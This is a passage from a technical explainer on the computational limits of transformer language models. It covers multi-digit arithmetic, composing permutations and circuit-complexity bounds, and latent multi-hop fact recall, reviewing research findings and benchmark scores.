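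This method works for two-digit sums because a rough estimate and a last digit are enough to identify the answer. For 45,454 + 54,546, they leave the middle digits undetermined. Even the leading digit is uncertain, because an estimate of about 100,000 fits both 99,999 and 100,000. A longer sum would need more pathways or some way to trace the carry, and the analysis of 36 + 59 doesn't show which, if either, the model has. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their analysis method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

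### Multiplication and the middle digits

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a well-known example of what language models could not do. In tests from early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written-out calculations. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because GPT-2 XL also failed on three-digit multiplications after training from scratch with one token per digit.

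The researchers proposed that models match fragments of calculations they have already seen. They drew each calculation as a graph whose nodes were intermediate results, and counted how often the fragment leading to each node appeared in the training data. The fragments appeared there much more often for problems the model got right. On four-digit by two-digit problems outside the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps that contained at least one error, so those answers can't have come from carrying out the steps correctly.

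The fragment counts show a correlation, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, and don't establish how the model reached any particular answer. Their measurements of individual digits are more revealing. They calculated how much knowing some input digits $X$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about an output digit $Y$:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product. The two leading digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's leading digit. But for the digits next to the ends, the best pair of input digits removes only around 10%. A model can thus get the first and last digits of an answer right, or nearly right, with simple lookups, but these hardly help with the digits in the middle.

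Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that this is where training gets stuck. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplications, with all numbers written lowest digit first. Their example, 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, shows what the model has to keep track of:

| Column | Sum of digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit written | Carry out |
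|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten-thousands | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred-thousands | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten-millions | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Writing the lowest digit first helps less in multiplication than in addition. The thousands column combines four products, and carries can be as large as 35 in a problem of this size. The written digit is only the last digit of the running total, so the model can't always tell from it how much to carry. It may have to go back to products from several earlier columns, which Bai and colleagues call a long-range dependency.

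Under standard training, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. A 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

Another two-layer model reached 100%. Its training examples initially included the written calculation, and Bai and colleagues removed a few more tokens of it on each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remained. They then compared the two models in three ways:

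- They changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the successful model, the middle digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on. In the other model, some of these effects were missing.
- They tried to read the running total off each model's internal vectors with a linear formula. This was far more accurate for the successful model.
- They examined where the successful model's attention went. In the first layer, each head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at that position. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the next digit.

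If the failing model lacked the running total, teaching it to compute that total should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues added a second training signal that penalised errors in predicting the running total from two of the second-layer heads. With this signal and no written steps, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

This is unusually good evidence about why a model failed. Two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, so the standard model did not fail for lack of depth. The task is expressible, but the model did not learn it from these data through ordinary training. The repair requires someone to know the right intermediate quantity in advance, and Bai and colleagues demonstrate it only for numbers of one length. Their 12-layer test also does not settle whether scale helps, since they cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

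### A chain in space or in time

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency comes from how researchers set up the problem, not from multiplication itself. Each step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits. Distant digits have to interact only because the model receives the numbers as a single line of text and has a fixed number of layers.

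To demonstrate this, Wei arranged the products of all pairs of bits in a two-dimensional grid. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updated every cell from its immediate neighbours until nothing changed. Products moved diagonally into their columns, and carries moved one cell at a time. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits. A transformer given the same grid learned the single-step update perfectly but failed on larger grids when it had to apply the update repeatedly.

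Wei is right that the distance between digits depends on the layout. But the new layout replaces that distance with a long sequence of updates, 4,106 of them for 4,096-bit numbers. Unlike the transformers in Bai and colleagues' experiments, the network also starts with a grid that already contains all the products, and its training supplied the correct next state for every intermediate grid. The result therefore fits with Bai and colleagues' finding that the right intermediate signal makes multiplication learnable. It also shows the value of letting the number of steps grow with the input, which is the idea behind looped transformers. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests one on addition and other tasks.

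At a fixed length, better training can greatly improve accuracy even without a new layout. Wei cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining reversed answers, more depth, balanced examples and a curriculum that moved from short numbers to long ones.

The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. Reasoning models can still fail on long sums, as GPT-5 did on binary addition in Altabaa and colleagues' tests. The task is easier for a model that can run code, because a language such as Python adds and multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly. The model then only has to copy the numbers correctly and choose the right operation. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that succeed at multiplication may be using tools in this way, in which case their scores do not measure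 what a forward pass can compute.

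## Composing permutations: the case where circuit theory predicts failure

If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can compose permutations of five objects for sequences of every length. The circuit bound does not rule out solving parity, addition or multiplication in one forward pass.

### The word problem for five objects

A permutation is a reordering. Five objects have 120 permutations, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Mathematicians call this set S5. The word problem for S5 is to take a sequence of these permutations and find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them in order.

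Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation as five digits, which give the place each object moves to. For example, 42315 moves the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, and leaves the others alone. Start with A B C D E and apply 42315, then 12534:

- 42315 gives D B C A E.
- 12534 leaves the first two places alone, moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth. That gives D B A E C.

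The single permutation 32514 has the same effect. Applying the two permutations in the opposite order gives E B D A C, so counting how often each permutation occurs isn't enough to determine the result.

Order also matters with three cups, but a circuit can account for it. Every permutation of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, either alone or followed by a swap of two fixed places. A swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it. A circuit can therefore count the swaps before each rotation and give the rotation a plus sign if the count is even or a minus sign if it is odd. It can then add up the signed rotations and take the remainder after division by 3. Threshold gates can do all of this at a fixed depth, so the three-cup game is in TC0.

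Mathematicians call a set of permutations "solvable" if it breaks down into layers of counting in roughly this way. The set of all permutations of four objects is also solvable, but S5, the set of all permutations of five objects, is not.

### How two five-cycles compute AND

Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem for S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof builds logic gates out of permutations. A five-cycle, which moves all five objects round a single loop, stands for 1, and the permutation that moves nothing stands for 0.

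Take the five-cycles $P = 23451$ and $Q = 31524$. Four instructions compute $x$ AND $y$:

1. If $x$ is 1, apply $P$.
2. If $y$ is 1, apply $Q$.
3. If $x$ is 1, apply the reverse of $P$, which is 51234.
4. If $y$ is 1, apply the reverse of $Q$, which is 24153.

If $x$ is 0, only $Q$ and its reverse remain, and they cancel. If $y$ is 0, $P$ and its reverse cancel. If both are 1, the objects pass through these orders:

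A B C D E → E A B C D → A C E D B → C E D B A → D C A E B

They don't return to where they started, because $Q$ comes between $P$ and its reverse. The combined effect is 35214, another five-cycle. Mathematicians call the pattern $PQP^{-1}Q^{-1}$ a commutator.

The output uses the same code as the inputs, a five-cycle for 1 and no change for 0, so it can feed another AND gate. Relabelling the places turns any five-cycle into any other, so the next gate can have whichever ones it requires. A NOT gate only requires adding the reverse of the five-cycle at the end, which turns a 1 into no change and a 0 into a five-cycle. AND and NOT together give OR.

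An AND gate uses each of its inputs twice, so each level of a circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long. A circuit that checks whether eight bits are all 1 has three levels and becomes 64 permutations. In general, a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes at most

$$4^{\,c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$$

permutations, which is only polynomial growth. Any problem in NC1 therefore translates into a word problem for S5 of manageable length, and the translation itself takes almost no computation.

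The trick fails with three cups because every commutator is then a rotation. Two rotations have the same effect in either order, so their commutator does nothing, and an AND of two ANDs would always come out as 0. With five cups, the nesting can go on indefinitely.

The word problem is also in NC1, because a circuit can combine the permutations in pairs. Theorists call such a problem NC1-complete. If circuits in TC0 could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

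Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, extend the translation to chess. They put a black rook and four black queens on five neighbouring squares. Any two of these pieces can trade places through a fixed series of legal moves. Swapping the first and third, for example, can be done in 12 moves, counting both sides. A list of moves can therefore encode any sequence of permutations, and telling whether the rook is back on its starting square is enough to solve the word problem. The proof assumes a notation that gives only each move's start and end squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

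### Why a forward pass stays inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) supplied the other half of the argument by proving that a fixed-depth transformer is in TC0 if it stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. For a text of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which is enough bits to point to any position or to give every position equal attention.

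The idea is to replace each part of a layer with a threshold circuit of fixed depth:

- To compare two positions, the layer combines a fixed quantity of short numbers. With $c \log_2 n$ bits of input there are only $n^c$ possible cases, so a circuit of polynomial size could store every answer in a table.
- To average over the text, it adds up to $n$ numbers and divides by a total. Threshold gates can do both at a depth that doesn't grow with $n$.
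- The small network at each position again works on a fixed quantity of short numbers.

One layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers gives another circuit of fixed depth.

A circuit family could have hard answers built into the circuit for each input length. To rule this out, theorists require a simple procedure that constructs all the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal gave a procedure that needs very little memory, and Altabaa and colleagues credit Chiang (2025) with a version that meets a stricter standard.

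Merrill and Sabharwal see a general tradeoff between parallelism and computational power. Transformers are in TC0 because their design is highly parallel, and parallelism makes it practical to train them at enormous scale. Other architectures that scale equally well will probably have similar limits.

### A conclusion with a condition

Together, the two halves imply that no fixed-depth transformer with about $\log n$ bits of precision and polynomial width can solve the word problem for S5 at every length, unless TC0 = NC1.

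Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal point out that nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

Long-held beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. The 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm and a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that the many other hardness results derived from the hypothesis are not false just because it is. The new algorithm concerns the running time of one problem, not circuit depth, so it isn't direct evidence about TC0. But it is a reason to give less weight to expert belief alone. A proof that TC0 = NC1 would be a similar surprise, because someone would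 have found a shallow circuit that nobody expected.

A month later, Anthropic proved a major conjecture in the opposite direction, VP ≠ VNP. The proof shows that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomially many operations to compute a polynomial called the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this the year's most important result in the field so far, but wrote that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Those classes include TC0 and NC1, so the proof doesn't suggest that they will be separated soon.

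Even if TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, transformers might still be unable to solve S5, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute.

A narrower result needs no unproven conjecture. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can compute only problems in AC0 if its numbers have a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, as they do in deployed models. Parity is not in AC0, and it is a special case of composing permutations in S5, in which each 1 swaps the same two objects and each 0 does nothing. Such a model therefore provably fails on S5 at some input length.

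In the other result, Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a text-generating transformer with $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions in succession unless its vectors grow as a power of the input length. The proof uses functions supplied as large tables in the input, so it does not cover S5, the group of permutations of five objects.

### A running state is not always enough

Recurrent networks can solve S5 with a single layer, since they only need to store the current permutation and update it. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, look as if they should be able to do the same. Each of their layers carries a state vector $h$ and updates it at every token $x$:

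$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba are in TC0, even though both update their state one token at a time. Written out, the state is a sum in which each earlier token is multiplied by all the matrices $A$ that came after it. In S4, every $A$ is the same matrix, so these products are powers of it. In Mamba, every $A$ is diagonal, so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying the numbers on their diagonals. Threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product at a fixed depth, without working through the updates in sequence.

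The shortcut disappears if $A$ can be any matrix and depends on the current token. Each permutation can then have its own matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying the matrices composes the permutations. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that one such layer solves S5.

They also trained the different architectures on three tasks, each with 60 possible states:

- **A5** consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Its word problem is NC1-complete, like that of S5.
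- **A4 × Z5** combines the even permutations of four objects with counting modulo 5. Order matters, but the set is solvable, so the task is in TC0.
- **Z60** is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter.

During training, each model received the correct running result after every step. The measure was the fewest layers each model needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each sequence length. On A5, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences got longer. An ordinary recurrent network and the modified state-space model needed only one layer at every length.

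That is what the theory predicts for A5. But the same three architectures also needed more and more layers for A4 × Z5, which is in TC0. They needed the extra layers when the order of the elements mattered, whether or not the problem was in TC0. Perhaps no fixed-depth transformer can solve A4 × Z5 either, or training doesn't find the solution. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal leave both possibilities open. The experiment therefore shows that transformers run short of layers on permutations, but not that the circuit bound is the reason.

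### Ten rounds for 1,024 permutations

The theorem is about handling inputs of every length, but real inputs have limited length. As in the shell game, a transformer can combine permutations in pairs, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024 of them. An attention head fetches the product stored 1 place back in the first round, 2 places back in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. In each round, the small network at each position then looks up the combined permutation in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If each round takes one layer, even a fairly small language model has enough layers for 1,024 permutations.

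*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) works out when such shortcuts exist for automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. For any automaton, some transformer can follow $T$ updates with a number of layers that grows as $\log T$. Solvable automata break down into counters and resettable memory cells, so the number of layers need not grow with $T$. For the others, including S5, a fixed number of layers is enough only if TC0 = NC1.

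Some shortcuts need only two layers. One example is tracking the position of someone who walks along a corridor, following instructions to step left or right and staying put if a wall is in the way. You don't have to follow every step from the start, because once you know when the walker last touched a wall, you only need to count the steps since then. Two layers are therefore enough however long the corridor or the list of instructions. As with a carry in addition, the result depends on the most recent event of a certain kind, here contact with a wall. Liu, Ash and colleagues found attention heads in a trained model that located this most recent contact.

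They then trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the models to memorise every possible input. For every automaton, including S5 and A5, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The more complex automata needed deeper models.

So depth didn't prevent these models from composing 100 permutations. But the figures are for the best run, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling as it went on. The models were also trained with the correct state as a label at every step. When Liu, Ash and colleagues hid most of those labels for S5, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned the task regardless of how many labels were missing.

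The learned shortcuts were also brittle. On parity and bracket matching, accuracy fell sharply once sequences were longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that they covered every position used in the test, helped but did not solve the problem. On parity, the models also did worse on strings of the same length as in training if the number of ones was unusual. Liu, Ash and colleagues suspect that the models count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd, which would be unreliable for counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network does not have to keep a count, because it stores only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

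### Two methods that trained models use

Li, Guo and Andreas studied which shortcut training finds for S5, if it can find one. They trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations, using both three and five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. They asked the models for the state after every permutation, then examined how the models computed it.

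The researchers considered several methods the model might use. A model that applied one permutation per layer would get the early states right in the shallow layers and the later ones in deeper layers, at a steady rate. A model that combined permutations in pairs would roughly double the number of steps it covered with each layer. To tell the methods apart, the researchers ran a model on a sequence with the first permutation changed, and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the original sequence. The layer at which a replacement stopped having an effect showed how far the information had travelled by then. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current state from each layer.

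They found no sign of step-by-step tracking. Every model they analysed in detail matched one of two methods:

- The associative method combines neighbouring stretches of permutations, so each layer doubles the number of steps covered.
- The parity-associative method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers. It then finds the rest by combining stretches as above.

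The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative method if they had not. Training a model first to predict whether a permutation was odd or even pushed it towards the parity-associative method.

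These models learned a form of parity early on, probably because their training labels gave the answer for every prefix of the sequence, including very short ones. In the experiments where transformers failed at parity, the only feedback was the answer for the whole string.

Models using either method were almost perfectly accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Associative models generally stayed accurate at longer lengths. In parity-associative models, the parity of the permutation was still correct at lengths where the full answer was wrong, which suggests that they combined the remaining information less robustly.

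Combining 100 permutations in pairs takes seven rounds. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough for 4,096 permutations at one round per layer, so the drop can't come from running out of layers. It more likely happens because each doubling needs its own attention pattern. A model that has only seen 100 permutations has never had to fetch a result from 128 places back, so its training doesn't reward weights that would do so correctly.

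### Learning one length at a time

A recurrent network has only one update rule to learn, and every step of every sequence trains it. But in a transformer, a longer sequence may use parts of the network that shorter ones never use. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how this difference affects the amount of training data each needs. In more than 200,000 training runs, they looked for the smallest training set from which a model could learn each task. The test sequences came from the same range of lengths as the training sequences, so the models didn't have to generalise to longer ones.

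Most of their tasks were additions modulo some number, and addition modulo 2 is parity. When a six-layer transformer had to give the running parity at every position, it needed 27 training sequences of up to 5 bits, but about 11,700 of up to 30 bits. An LSTM needed 4 and 2, respectively. Longer sequences contain more labelled steps, which should make learning easier, as it did for the LSTM. When only the final answer was labelled, the transformer didn't learn parity on sequences of up to 20 bits, while the LSTM needed 64 sequences.

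To see whether models reuse what they learn, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared two ways of covering a range of lengths. One is to train a separate model for each length, where a model for length $n$ needs $N_n$ examples. The other is to train one model on all the lengths together, which needs $N_{\text{joint}}$ examples. They call the ratio the sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

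A value well above 1 means that training on one length helps with the others. A value near 1 means that the model learns each length more or less from scratch, and a value below 1 means that the lengths interfere with one another.

On addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks scored far above 1 when they had to give the running total at every position or only the final answer. The transformer scored near or below 1 in every format. Its lowest score, 0.28, came when it wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the whole input. It generally needed the least data in that format, but one model for all lengths took about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. Ebrahimi and colleagues report the same patterns for S5.

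The sharing factor also correlated with length generalization. Models with a high factor could solve sequences twice as long as any in training, while models with a factor of 1 or less could not. The pattern of failure was shared by addition modulo 5, which is in TC0, and S5, which is thought not to be. This suggests that the failures come from how transformers learn rather than from the circuit bound. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the bound must still matter for long enough sequences, but in these experiments training failed at lengths well below those where depth would be the limit.

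## Multi-hop recall: chaining facts without writing them down

Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two lookups, called hops, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers call Texas, which doesn't appear in the question, the bridge entity. Writing "Texas" first splits the problem into two easy questions, but a model that must answer immediately has to make both hops in one forward pass. Models often fail at this even when they get each hop right on its own.

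The failure seems to come from where the model stores its facts and how it learned them. No circuit bound explains it. Each hop is a table lookup of fixed depth, so two hops need only twice that depth, and a model with dozens of layers should have more than enough.

### One trip through the layers

A language model keeps the facts it has learned in its weights, and in an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights. For the Dallas question, the lower layers first have to add information about Texas to the vector at the word "Dallas". Attention then carries that information to the end of the question, where higher layers combine it with "capital" to get Austin. So the first hop has to finish early enough to leave some layers for the second, and those layers have to contain the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the model stores that fact only in lower layers, the second hop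 can't use it, because those layers have already run.

Chaining facts inside the model is like reading an encyclopedia only once, from front to back. You could follow a reference from Dallas to Texas, because Dallas comes first, but not from Texas to Dallas. A model asked directly for the capital of Texas can use that fact wherever it is stored, so getting each hop right separately doesn't show that the model can chain them.

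Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 for each hop on 45,595 two-hop questions. To find the first hop, they changed a question to point to a particular bridge entity, like replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas", and checked whether the model's vectors moved towards that entity's name. This happened about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. To find the second hop, they strengthened the bridge entity in the model's vectors and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the question named the bridge entity directly. This happened 60% of the time. Both happened in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance.

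These averages are weak evidence for a chain, because the two effects coincided about as often as they would if they were independent (70% of 60% is 42%). But the results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both effects appeared more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second, possibly because their upper layers lacked the necessary facts.

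### Giving the lower layers a second chance

Li and colleagues traced permutations using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's vectors with ones from another run. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used the same technique on two-hop questions in six Llama and Pythia models.

They first used it to read vectors. For the Dallas question, they would take the vector at "Dallas" from some layer and insert it into a prompt that gets the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about Texas, the vector contained the bridge entity. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17.

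Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. They could still read the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, so the first hop had often worked and the error came afterwards. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the final answer was wrong.

If the model had identified Texas too late, feeding the result back to the lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues ran each question the model had failed, saved a vector from a higher layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same word in a lower layer. The layers above then processed it as usual. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures without new training or facts.

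In those percentages, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, the successful patches at the last word mostly went from high layers to low ones, as one would expect if the lower layers held facts that the upper layers lacked.

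### Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it, using the same feature-based method they applied to 36 + 59. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that promoted the answer "Austin".

To check that the Texas features mattered, the researchers replaced them with features for other places. The model answered "Sacramento" when given California's features and "Constantinople" when given those of the Byzantine Empire. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce these answers, so at least part of the computation went through Texas. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using both two-step recall and a shortcut.

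Other questions may not separate into such clear stages. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer can become readable before the bridge entity does, which challenges the idea that each hop has its own layers, in the same order as the hops. This result would be hard to explain if the model always completed one lookup before starting the next, but less surprising if it activated several likely answers early and narrowed them down later.

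### Facts that a model can state but not use

It is hard to tell from real questions what a model learned during training, so Balesni and colleagues (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. They had some success when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact, such as a person's favourite programming language, with a real fact about that language.

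One likely reason a real fact is easier to use is that ordinary text uses well-known facts in many ways, including as the second step of a longer inference. An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, supports this. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, which they split into two groups. The model saw every fact on its own, but its two-hop training questions used facts from the first group only.

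The model soon memorised the training questions. Much later, it began to answer new two-hop questions made from the same group of facts, and eventually got them all right. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 setup this experiment follows, had already found this delay, known as grokking, in two-hop recall. With still more training, Zhang and colleagues' model improved on questions whose first hop came from the second group, but it stayed near chance when the second hop came from that group, however long the training went on.

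A model can learn that Austin is the capital of Texas and still be unable to use that fact as the second hop when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It first needs training questions that use the fact as a second hop, such as the same question about Houston or El Paso.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to where the model looks up facts. When it answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look those facts up. They confirmed that, for one-hop questions, a linear formula could predict the top layer's vector from the vector at layer 5. The formula fitted much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had a lookup to do.

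They then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that any fact available for the first hop was also available for the second. The model then generalised to every type of two-hop question, including those it had failed before. Sharing weights doesn't add layers, so the original model can't have failed for lack of depth. This is the clearest evidence that storage and training cause the problem, though it comes from a small model in an artificial world.

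Longer chains are harder to learn. Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Training on shorter chains first reduced the amount of data needed but did not remove the problem.

### When the facts are in the prompt

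A model needs fewer layers if it can read the facts instead of recalling them. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied a task called $k$-hop induction. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token right after it. In the sequence C A B C A, one hop from the final A goes back to the first A and then to B. The model makes $k$ such hops, each starting where the last one ended.

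A transformer can follow $k$ hops in about $\log_2 k$ layers by doubling, as it can with permutations. Each position first computes where one hop leads. In the next layer, it copies the destination stored there, which is two hops away. Each further layer doubles the number of hops.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also proved that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, a transformer whose width grows more slowly than its input needs about this many layers. Under this conjecture, machines that exchange messages in rounds (the MPC model) need a number of rounds that grows as $\log n$ to tell one ring of $n$ points from two rings half that size. As Altabaa and colleagues explain, such machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a shallower transformer would contradict the conjecture. Training can find a good solution, since Altabaa and colleagues'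 small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs.

The doubling method works because every link in the chain is in the text, so the model can process all the links at once. A model that has to recall its facts can't look up the capital of the bridge state before it knows which state that is, unless it looks up the capitals of many states in advance. This may be why Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers grew linearly rather than logarithmically.

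But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year that takes two hops to find. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably beat that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no background text. Small transformers can learn hops when trained specifically on them, but models seem to learn the skill late from ordinary text.

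### Right answers without two hops

The Dallas question is a good example of two-hop recall but a poor test of it. "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many texts, so a model could get the answer from that association alone. It could also guess, because a question about a well-known American city has few likely answers. A benchmark of such questions would make models look much better at chaining facts than they are.

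Biran and colleagues removed some of these cases by testing models on shortened questions, such as "the capital of the state is" or "the capital of Dallas is", and dropping any question a model still answered correctly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further and excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Among questions whose separate hops a model could answer, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

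Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from largely unrelated facts. One example asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose questions with enough possible answers that always picking the most likely one would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which models may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so neither missing knowledge nor unclear wording explains many of its failures without reasoning first.

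### Recent scores without written reasoning

Greenblatt required each model to answer immediately. Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no useful information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
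| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Filler doesn't add layers, so it can't increase the maximum number of steps in a chain. It may let the model try a lookup at several positions in parallel. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding filler.

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini would have got about 19% of them right if the fourth hop had reduced its accuracy by the same proportion as the third. The steeper fall suggests that the model runs out of capacity for another hop, rather than just having a fixed chance of error at each one. The comparison is rough, though, because the four-hop questions also involve somewhat different facts.

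Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the model's answer and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

Another of Greenblatt's tests separates the number of facts from the length of the chain. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their steps. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Both lookups can happen at the same time, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the question right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%. Asking instead for the element whose atomic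 number equals the sum adds a lookup that depends on the results of the first two, and the models' scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables with the facts for every hop. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 had done worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts. It therefore struggled mostly with recalling facts in sequence, and much less with following a chain of links in the text.

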